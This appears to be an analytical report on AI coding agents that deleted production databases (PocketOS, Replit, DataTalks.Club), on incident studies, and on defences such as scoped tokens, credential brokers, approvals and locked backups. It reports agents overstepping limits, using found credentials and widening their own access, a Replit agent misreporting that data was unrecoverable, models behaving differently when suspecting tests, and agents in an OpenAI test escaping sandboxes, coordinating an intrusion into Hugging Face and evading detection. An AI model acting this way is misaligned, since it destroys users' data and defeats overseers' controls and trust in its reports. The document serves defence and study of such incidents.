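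Crane wrote his post 30 hours after the deletion. The "30-hour timeline" in its subtitle refers to that interval, not the length of the outage. By then PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers could work again, though with large gaps in their records. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane posted on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, so the recent records were missing for about three days. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's gives the hour the service came back.

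Techzine reported early on that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS now has all of it. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as hardware failure, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

### One change at each step

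Several things had to go wrong in turn, and a single change at any of these steps would probably have prevented the loss.

| Step | Why nothing stopped it | Change that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix | Only written instructions told it to avoid destructive actions | Software that made it wait for a person's approval |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | It could read files that its task did not require | Storing the token where the agent could not read it |
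| The token worked on the production volume | The token covered the whole account | A token that could change domains and nothing else |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | The 48-hour delay in Railway's control panel did not apply to requests sent by software | The same delay for every request |
| The visible backups went too | They depended on the volume they were meant to protect | A separate copy that PocketOS could restore itself |

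Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane says they cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where they work but not which operations they allow. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, a token limited to that service might still have been able to delete the live database.

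Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from software. The delay would help just as much if a person or an ordinary script sent the wrong command. The approval step in the first row, however, depends on covering every way an agent might delete something.

### A freeze that existed only in writing

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing it, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent told him the platform could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites the case as one that became public on X and forced Replit to update its agent.

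The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which could still write to the database. PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which fits both cases.

### The missing file at DataTalks.Club

Late on February 26, an agent erased the live site behind DataTalks.Club's online data engineering courses. Fortune (2026) reported the deletion in March. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible, published his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata.

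Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes them according to a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it has built. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. While Claude was working, he copied the old state file across so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

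Claude instead replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. The command removed the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

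Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get a faster answer, he had paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill.

A person was watching this time and could have objected. But the agent's explanation would have been reasonable if Terraform had still been using the new state file, and Grigorev had not noticed the switch. Approval only helps if the person giving it can see what the command will affect. Grigorev describes the incident as his own fault, and now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

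Agents can also take a service down without destroying its data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division that occurred after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to delete and recreate an environment. Few details are public, so it is hard to judge how much the agent's permissions contributed.

### A demonstration with the instruction planted

*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a controlled test in which an agent deleted a table of insurance claims from a production database. A developer asked the agent to make a fix described in a work ticket. The agent loaded a "skill", a reusable file of instructions for handling tickets, which included an instruction to delete the table. The agent already had a connection to the database with permission to delete the table.

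This test is weaker evidence about accidents than it first appears, because the agent followed an instruction that the testers had planted. That makes it closer to a hijacking than to the PocketOS case, where the agent came up with the deletion itself. The test does show that an agent may treat a loaded file as having the same authority as its user. Migdal reports only one demonstration and no failure rate, so how often this would happen is unknown. The article also promotes security platforms that check agents' requests.

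### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had made the deletion. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane published the reply as a confession, and it became the best-known part of the story.

PocketOS can use the logs to confirm which command the agent ran and whether anyone had asked for a deletion, so those parts of the agent's answer are useful. It cannot confirm the stated reason this way, because a language model does not keep a separate record of its motives that it can look up later. The agent wrote its answer from the text in its context, which by then included the rules, the failed task, the deletion and a question that called for an explanation. Another model given the same text could probably have written a similar confession without having deleted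 anything.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts may not describe what produced the action, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents that depend on it. An explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence and may get plain facts wrong. For example, the Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be restored.

The PocketOS answer can also be read in two ways. Crane emphasises that the agent knew the rules and broke them. But if the agent really assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, it made a factual mistake about what the volume contained. Clearer labels might have prevented that mistake, but would have done little to stop an agent that knowingly ignored the rules.

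Experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR argued outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. For PocketOS, an investigator could rebuild the task and run it 100 times with the volume labelled as production and 100 times without the label. Confusion about the volume would be the better explanation if the label stopped most of the deletions, but if it made no difference, the confession would have been misleading.

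### Counts from social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched posts on X for incidents of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. They collected 3,391,950 posts that contained a screenshot or a link to a chat, dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

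The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The rise could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents or better evidence in the posts. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart because they don't know how many times agents worked normally.

About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate, and if Claude wrongly accepted just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 reports would be mistakes. A constant error rate would not explain the growth in reports, though,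 because false reports would have risen only about 1.7-fold.

Many of the incident accounts also rely on what an agent said after its user confronted it. In one, an agent "admitted" that it had recommended a design because of a "control bias", a statement that has the same weakness as the PocketOS confession.

Only some of the 698 incidents involved damage to production systems, and most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also warn that poor understanding of instructions could explain the database deletions better than scheming does.

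The centre's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count and recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The earlier study had already found 319 in the month to March 12, so if the method stayed the same, part of July's increase was a return to the earlier level after a quieter June. News of the Hugging Face intrusion may also have prompted more people to post about their own agents in July.

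### Counts from company records and tests

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involved both. None of the agents effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the logs.

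METR chose its own test cases from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating because they were interesting. Anthropic's published reports supplied 21 of the 44 cases on the list, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. The list therefore shows what kinds of behaviour occur, but it is weak evidence of how common they are or which company's agents are worst.

The word "knowingly" also excludes many accidents. The DataTalks.Club deletion probably doesn't qualify, because nothing suggests the agent knew it was deleting the live platform. The PocketOS incident is harder to classify, because the agent may have been mistaken about the volume but still used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

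Companies that run the models can calculate how often unwanted actions occur because they know how much normal activity there was. In a report on its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic says certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is one model response, and an agent may need hundreds for one job. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the risk were independent for each response, a job with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of at least one such action. Most of these actions would presumably do much less damage than deleting a database.

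### A test with outside credentials in reach

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a test that resembles one step of the PocketOS case. It put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The result may therefore apply to ordinary customers too, although Fable has extra safeguards.

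Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. By a rough calculation, if Mythos 5.2 never used an outside credential when it suspected a test, and otherwise did so as often as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. If it suspected a test in half of the scenarios and never used an outside credential in those, its rate in the other half would be 6.2%, still far below 39%. Counting its stated suspicions would not settle whether suspicion explains the drop, because a model may suspect a test without writing so.

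### Poor access or poor judgement

If poor access design is the main cause of these accidents, similar losses should occur with any model, and with scripts and tired engineers, and narrower permissions should prevent most of the losses. If poor judgement by the model is the main cause, models with the same access should behave differently from one another, losses should fall as models improve, and some agents should find ways around sensible restrictions.

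The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases strongly support the access explanation. In each, one set of permissions could delete both the live database and the backups visible to the customer. The data survived because the hosting company held another copy out of the customer's reach. An engineer working without the state file could have made much the same mistake as Grigorev's agent. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev now argues that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command.

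But an ordinary script would not have searched PocketOS's files for another token. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found other agents that extended their own access. A Gemini agent changed a settings file to give itself permission to write to a code repository. Another agent, which was supposed to create a demonstration account, used stored credentials to add a paid subscription directly to a production database. Poor judgement explains these cases better, although they come from users' posts that the researchers could not fully verify.

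Anthropic's test is more direct evidence because the models had comparable opportunities and used them at very different rates. The AISI tests in late July also suggest a difference between models. Agents exceeded the limits of their tests in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of that activity came from a sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

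The severity of these accidents probably depends mostly on how access is designed, while an agent's judgement has more effect on how often it takes the dangerous step. At the rates in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 would use an outside credential in about 390 of 1,000 tasks where one was in reach, and Mythos 5.2 in about 31. If none of those credentials could delete a live database, neither model could do what the PocketOS agent did. But a company can only restrict permissions it knows about, and Crane says PocketOS did not know that its domain token could delete anything. A model less willing to use a token it happened to find might still have prevented the loss.

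## Limiting what a stolen or misused credential can do

PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains. If Railway had restricted the token to that job, the agent's deletion request would have failed with an error. Most preventive defences are designed to limit the damage when an intruder eventually gets hold of a credential or an agent misuses one it already has.

### Two tokens for the same job

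Suppose Marlow Cycles wants an agent to answer customers' questions about their bookings. Marlow's cloud account contains a database of 20 tables, a website, a build server and a backup store, which makes 23 possible targets. An agent could do four things to each: read it, change it, delete it or give someone else access to it.

A careful engineer would give the agent a token that can only read the bookings table and expires after ten minutes, but one in a hurry might issue a token that can manage the whole account for a year.

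| | Whole account, one year | One table, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | All 20 tables, the website's code and the backups | The bookings table |
| Data it can change or delete | Everything in the account | None |
| Can it create new credentials? | Yes | No |
| Combinations of target and action | 92 | 1 |
| Requests at one per second | About 31.5 million | 600 |

An agent with the account token could delete everything in the first minute, so the token's one-year lifetime matters less than the last row suggests. The long lifetime mainly gives other people time to find the token, perhaps months later in a log or a public file. The token's ability to create credentials is more serious, since the new ones may keep working after Marlow revokes the original.

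Even the ten-minute token leaves the bookings exposed. If the table has 40,000 rows and an agent makes one request per second, each returning 100 rows, it could copy the whole table in under seven minutes. A five-minute token would still expose 30,000 rows, but a token limited to the customer who is asking would expose only that customer's bookings.

### Least privilege when the task is unpredictable

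In the Hugging Face intrusion, least privilege kept one agent away from a cluster's stored secrets, but other accounts had far more access than they needed.

Someone has to work out what access each job needs, and because a job breaks if it has too little, it is easier to allow too much. Kaplan's *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data* cites a survey in which 74% of organisations said agents often end up with more access than necessary. The figure reflects what organisations believe about their systems, and Kaplan's employer, Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells access controls for agents.

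Booth and colleagues ask but do not answer how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. One partial answer is to grant permission for each action as it comes up. NIST's *Back to the Future* points to a standard called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software ask for narrow permissions. Marlow's agent could then request permission to refund $30 on one booking without ever holding a general permission to issue refunds.

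The system has to check an agent's permissions on every request. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies describes a hypothetical support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. After an intruder takes over one of its components, the agent keeps using the old permissions to reach customers' accounts.

Some agents also widen their own access, like the Gemini agent that edited a settings file to give itself write access to a code repository. The six agencies recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. Enforcing this requires storing the permissions where the agent cannot edit them, because an agent can ignore a written rule, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze.

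How narrowly customers can limit a credential also depends on what their suppliers offer. Railway apparently did not offer PocketOS a token limited to managing domains. An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm. For example, an agent allowed to refund $30 can refund the wrong person.

### Tokens that expire and work from one place

Most tokens are "bearer" tokens, which a system accepts from anyone who presents them. Giving a token a short life reduces the chance that it still works when someone finds it leaked, but GitGuardian reports that 60.4% of identities held long-lived secrets. Hugging Face users had published 14 working tokens in a public dataset. If those had expired after an hour, the agents would probably have found nothing they could use.

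Tying a token to one workload, meaning one running program on a particular machine, protects against thieves who act quickly. The service that issues the token first checks which program is requesting it and where that program is running. The program keeps a private key that never leaves the machine, and the token names the matching public key. The program signs each request with the private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The OpenAI agents shared stolen credentials on their message board, and this kind of token would have been useless to every agent except those that controlled the original machine.

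Those few agents could still have done a lot of damage. An intruder who controls a machine can send requests from it and ask for a new token whenever the old one expires. Some of the credentials that agents took from Hugging Face's workers were already temporary.

Short token lifetimes also make a company more dependent on the service that issues the tokens. If Marlow's tokens last ten minutes and the service goes down for 15, every program that relies on it will stop. Hour-long tokens would keep most programs running through that outage, but would give a thief six times as long to use a stolen token. A company might reasonably use hour-long tokens for reading bookings and ten-minute tokens for anything that can delete them.

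A stolen signing key defeats both defences, because an intruder can use it to forge a token with any expiry date, permissions or workload. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) describes two earlier attacks of this kind. The intruders in the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, forged login statements and so bypassed multi-factor authentication. In the other attack, foreign intruders used a signing key for a supplier's commercial customers to forge tokens for government email, which the supplier's systems wrongly accepted. The intruders took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

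The OpenAI agents forged tokens at both companies. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST advises companies to fully invalidate and destroy signing keys once they replace them. At OpenAI, a key that agents stole on July 13 still worked six days later. Special hardware can keep a signing key from leaving the machine, though an intruder inside the service may still be able to request signatures.

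Agents obtained year-long tokens from OpenAI's package service but failed to use them to gain administrator rights. How long a token lasts matters much less when it gives very little access.

### One identity for each agent

An agent with its own identity has its own account and keys, which the company links to the person or system the agent works for. The company can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the others, and its logs can show that Alice's agent deleted a file. If the agent shared Alice's account, the logs would show only that Alice deleted it. The six agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it.

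Many agents used the same credential for OpenAI's package service, so the service had no good way to keep agents out of each other's files. Separate accounts with separate storage would probably have prevented the first message board, but they would not have prevented the second, which agents built through requests that needed no login.

Large organisations may find this hard to manage. GitGuardian says machine and software identities now outnumber employees 109 to 1, and agents that exist for a few minutes add to the total. If organisations don't delete each identity when its agent shuts down, old accounts will pile up for intruders to find.

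Consumers' agents are harder still to limit, because many people give an agent their own password, and the agent then looks like an ordinary customer to the company. NIST describes a similar problem with agents that run under an employee's account on a laptop, and recommends putting them in a tightly controlled container. It also argues that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers. That seems right, since a customer who wants to book a gym class has no reason to set up a second account for an agent.

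An identity only establishes which agent is making a request. A thief who steals the agent's keys can also use its identity, and an agent that misunderstands its task will act on that mistake under its own identity.

### A broker that holds the secrets

A company can also keep credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a broker, a separate program that holds the credentials. The broker checks the request against the company's rules, adds the credential, passes the request on and returns only the result. The agent never receives the credential, so it cannot leak it or use it elsewhere.

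A credential broker would have protected the live passwords that a coding assistant leaked after it failed to find a configuration file. It would also have helped at PocketOS if the company had moved every token into the broker, including the forgotten one in the unrelated file. The attack tool Strix used a similar method to avoid exposing its key to a decoy service.

The protection depends on which requests the broker accepts. Suppose Marlow's broker lets the agent run any database command. The agent doesn't know the password, but it can still delete the bookings. If the broker offers only "look up a booking" and "change a pick-up time", the agent can't delete them. However, an engineer has to build each new function before the agent can use it.

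A broker is also a tempting target. OpenAI's package service was in effect a broker for internet access, and the agents found ways to misuse it. Storing every secret in one place also means that one breach can expose many of them. Agents that gained administrator rights at OpenAI read 956 secrets from its central store.

A broker cannot stop people from handing over secrets. The Model Context Protocol lets tools ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to request a password. Under the protocol's rules, tools should not use it to ask for sensitive information.

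### Approval for what cannot be undone

Some actions are dangerous enough to require a person's approval even when the credential is valid. The six agencies recommend human approval for system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, and human review before logs are deleted. They also say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. An agent that makes this decision can get it wrong, as the PocketOS agent did when it guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment.

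The best place for the check at PocketOS would have been Railway, the hosting company. If Railway had required a person to confirm the deletion of a production volume, it would not have mattered which token the agent found or what instructions it had ignored.

People stop reading approval requests carefully when they get too many. NIST compares the problem to "MFA bombing", in which an intruder sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. If Marlow's agents asked for 300 approvals a day and each took 20 seconds to read, someone would spend 100 minutes a day on them and would probably start clicking "allow" without reading. Reviewing three deletions a day at two minutes each would take six minutes. NIST mentions approving the agent's plan in advance as one way to reduce prompts.

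The approver also has to see the right information, which Grigorev lacked at DataTalks.Club. A prompt with the warning "this will delete the live database and its backups" would have been more useful, especially if the hosting system had generated it. The approval should apply only to that exact request, so the agent can't change the target afterwards.

Agents can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI offers a mode in Codex in which a second model examines requests for elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI tested this mode on runs from the Hugging Face incident, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The results are promising, but an intruder who can keep trying could still succeed using the few actions that the reviewer misses.

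The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Having more agents approve an action adds little protection if they share the same goal or model. In July, one of OpenAI's agents paused before attacking Hugging Face until another posted "GO", and a vote among several agents might have approved the attack just as readily.

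Some emergency actions should not require approval. Marlow's 24-hour wait for permission to revoke keys would have let a ten-hour intrusion finish. A company can usually reissue a revoked key, so letting staff or software revoke keys without approval is much safer than letting them delete a database without it.

### Separate test and production systems

The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, but a token it could read there also worked on production. To separate the two properly, a company needs different accounts and credentials for each, and ideally no network connection between them. A mistaken deletion in the staging account then destroys only staging data.

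Keeping Grigorev's two websites apart would have cost perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Separation costs larger companies more, because they have to run duplicate systems and keep them similar enough that test results apply to production.

Engineers often weaken the separation later. They copy real customer records into the test database to make it realistic, or use one build server for both environments. Marlow's build server tests new code and also installs it on the live website, so an intruder who gains full control of the server can reach production through a connection the company needs every day. Marlow could run the tests on one server and use another to install only code that a person has approved.

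A test environment can also endanger other people's systems. OpenAI was not testing its agents on production, but they still reached Hugging Face's.

### Why OpenAI's internet block failed

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls which parts can communicate. Limits on outbound traffic control what those parts can contact outside the network. OpenAI had both to some degree, and its outbound controls stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet.

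But blocking the direct connection left open the indirect one through the package service. Anyone isolating an agent therefore has to check every machine it can contact, and everything those machines can contact in turn.

The agents also misused a connection that OpenAI had approved. Some research workloads could read web pages through a caching service, and in May agents used it to create repositories and relays on Hugging Face. A firewall also offers little protection against someone who can reconfigure the network around it. On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points into OpenAI's network.

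OpenAI's rebuilt research environment tries to deal with each of these problems.

| New layer | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| High-risk code runs inside its own virtual machine | Agents had gained control of machines that hosted their containers |
| Network rules at the sandbox, and separate ones for the whole cluster | One failed rule could open a way out |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a caching service | The package service fetched outside material for the agents |
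| Gateways and firewalls that workloads cannot change | Agents had created new entry points with stolen credentials |

OpenAI says that even if agents took over a whole cluster, they should find few or no ways out. In its August report, the company describes this design and says that initial security assessments were under way, so the report is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how well the layers work. The caching service needs the closest attention because it again acts for agents that have no connection of their own, though OpenAI restricts it to specific uses and allows it to fetch live pages only case by case, for lower-risk work.

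The layers help most if they fail independently, as the calculation with Marlow's three controls showed. If one administrator's credential allows changes to both sets of network rules, an agent that steals it may get through both. Chu argues that a control in one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter that looks for hostile instructions in the text an agent reads would not detect a flaw in the package service.

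Stricter network rules slow work down. OpenAI ran the package service because agents needed software for their tasks, and it describes its old rules as a balance between security and usefulness. Companies with older systems may not know which connections they need until they block one.

Agents can also misuse destinations that they are allowed to reach. The workers that agents took over at Hugging Face fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which the workers also contacted for legitimate work. Limiting each worker to the few datasets it was processing would have been more effective than allowing the whole site. In other cases, the agents used a screenshot website to load pages, then read the text from the images.

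### Backups that the same credential cannot delete

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back because their hosting companies held copies that the agents could not reach. A company can arrange this deliberately by keeping backups in a separate account that can only be opened with a credential production systems don't have. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a backup until a set date, while still letting the production system add a new one each night.

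This would limit Marlow's loss from a deletion to at most the last 24 hours of bookings. Hourly copies would reduce the loss further but cost more to store. Marlow would also have to practise restoring the data, so that it isn't doing this for the first time while customers wait for their bicycles.

A retention lock is less useful against slow changes. If Marlow keeps copies for 30 days and an agent has been altering prices for 45, every copy contains false records. Keeping one copy a month for a year would help, but Marlow would then hold customers' data for longer, so a theft could expose more of it.

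Backups don't prevent data theft, and can make it easier. An intruder with a credential that can read the backup store can copy the whole customer database without touching the live system, which is the one Marlow is most likely to be watching. The backups therefore need to be encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. Even so, a separate, locked backup is probably the best value of these defences for a small company, because it allows recovery whether an intruder deleted the data or an agent or engineer did so by mistake.

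### What official guidance requires

Nearly all the official guidance on agents' access is voluntary. The six agencies' guide, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, "strongly recommends" its measures but sets no penalty for ignoring them. It lists least privilege and credentials that expire when the job is complete among the measures an organisation should have in place before using any agents.

The same guide advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated this advice to individuals in August, after the gym booking incident. A company that followed this advice would not give an agent the key to its live website, and many of the defences above would matter less. But companies already use agents to install code and look after servers, so the detailed advice is likely to be more useful than the general warning.

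NIST's draft on tokens uses stricter language, but conformance is voluntary for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers unless a policy, contract or grant makes it binding. A government department could therefore make the recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. According to NIST, the capitalised "MUST" in the draft only describes what an organisation has to do to claim that it follows the guideline.

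NIST's work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues contains questions but no rules, and the first project it proposes would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has since published a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but still has to draft a project description.

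Advice can gain legal weight even if no law requires anyone to follow it. If Congress passed the bill that would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, a court might well consider these agencies' recommendations when deciding what counted as reasonable.

### Patching faster than attackers

Patching removes flaws that could let an intruder in or let an agent gain more permissions. On July 19, OpenAI's agents took over a machine by adapting a published exploit for a known Linux flaw. That method would have failed on an up-to-date system. But no patch existed for the two dataset flaws at Hugging Face.

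The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours and to combine several less serious flaws into a serious attack. Many companies fix the flaws with the highest severity ratings first, which becomes less reliable if an agent can break in by combining three minor ones.

Software maintainers may struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI can find them. One agent is enough to find a flaw, but a safe fix can involve redesigning code, testing it on many systems and persuading users to install the update.

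Rushing out a patch is also risky, because a faulty patch can take a service down. A company has to weigh that risk against the chance of an attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a break-in would cost Marlow $200,000 and a failed patch $5,000. Installing a patch at once has a 5% chance of failure, so the expected cost is $250. Testing it for three days first removes that risk but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. If the daily chance of an attack through the flaw is 0.2%, waiting costs about $1,200 on average, so Marlow should install the patch immediately. At 0.02%, waiting costs about $120 and is the better choice.

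A flaw in the public booking website probably belongs in the first group, and one in an office printer that outsiders can't reach in the second. Marlow can lower both risks by testing the patch on one machine before updating the others, and by keeping a way to return to the old version. If no patch exists yet, Marlow can disconnect the vulnerable service from the internet or reduce its permissions.

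An agent that maintains the servers may handle some of this work, but its instructions can lead it to weaken security. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarting it.

Patching also doesn't disable credentials that an intruder has already taken. If the owner of the notebook server in Sysdig's case had patched it an hour after the break-in, the stolen cloud keys would still have worked until someone revoked them.

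## Detecting and stopping an attacking agent

A stolen key works until someone notices a problem and revokes it. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI were both slow to act on warnings. Hugging Face's security software detected the intrusion, but OpenAI's agents kept working for about 58 hours after first obtaining production credentials there. OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but let the test continue.

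### What the logs show

An attacking agent typically appears in logs as bursts of brief actions, parallel sessions under one account, and valid credentials used in new places. Ordinary automation produces many of the same signs.

| Sign | Example | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of short actions | Dozens of commands on one server within a minute | A build server testing new code |
| Many parallel sessions | One account active on 40 machines | A service adding machines at a busy time |
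| A valid credential in an unusual place | A worker's token arriving from another company's cloud | A move to a new supplier |
| Repeats of a command that had already worked | The same request twice within seconds | A script that retries after a slow reply |
| Contact with an unfamiliar website | Uploads to a text-sharing site | An update that fetches files from a new address |

The volume of activity alone is a poor way to detect an attacking agent. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents averaged about five recorded actions a minute, a rate a build server can easily exceed.

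Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, lists other traits that Hugging Face's responders noticed. The agents repeated steps that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Some of their searches mentioned the test they were taking. Elastic recommends using these traits to interpret other alerts, but advises against blocking anything based on them alone.

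Elastic's main advice is to watch for outcomes. Suppose Marlow Cycles runs a program that resizes customers' photographs. The program has no reason to open a command line, collect passwords or send encoded data to an unfamiliar website, whoever is controlling it. Elastic recommends keeping alarms for such events on, even for an approved agent, and relaxing those for routine activity, such as repeated software installation on a build server. It doesn't claim that its rules cover everything the agents tried.

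Stolen credentials are harder to detect because a login with a stolen key appears in the logs as a success, as Cardiet (2026) points out in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises companies to look for machine accounts that behave like a very fast, tireless person. If an account has read one table every night for a year and suddenly requests every secret in the cluster, someone should investigate. But this only works if each program has its own account, which was not the case at OpenAI, where test runs shared a credential.

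The agents also sent commands through more than 100 single-use addresses on a public service that records web requests. Such services have good reputations, so traffic to them doesn't set off most alarms. The agents encoded much of the data too. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face recovered four times as many once it had the encoding key.

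Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, counts only 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total. Hatagale suggests that companies replay Hugging Face's published record through their own alarms to see which action first triggers one, and whether the same alarm goes off during normal work. An alarm on action 5,000 would probably have come early on July 11, and one on action 12,500 close to midnight. The numbering includes actions on the outside launchpad, which Hugging Face could not see at the time, so no company in its position could have caught the earliest ones.

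### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. Each early probe looked too minor to escalate, but the model linked several signals that together indicated an attack.

Accounts differ on why the response was still slow. noze writes that the signals were never connected during the attack. Hatagale and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* both report that the software connected them but that the alert never reached the on-call team. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that linking the signals revealed the compromise, which fits the second account better. July 11 and 12 were a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

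The company then used defending agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Cardiet puts it at about an hour, but that figure isn't in the disclosure.

The agents' accuracy is less clear. METR, which also had to delegate much of its reading to agents, called them "often-unreliable". Missing a stolen credential is much worse than wrongly listing one, because the intruder may get back in, while a wrong listing only makes the company replace one key unnecessarily. It therefore makes sense to have the agents list anything doubtful and to have people check what they leave out.

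In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face similarly wrote that agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". A company that reads its logs by hand may fall further behind as an attack continues.

### Alerts that did not stop the test

On June 27, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test. They also saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

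The tool had worked, and the responders had understood most of what was happening. The agents' task was to attack a program inside the test, so scanning OpenAI's own network went beyond it. But a hacking test produces suspicious traffic, which may have made it easy to treat the alert as part of the exercise.

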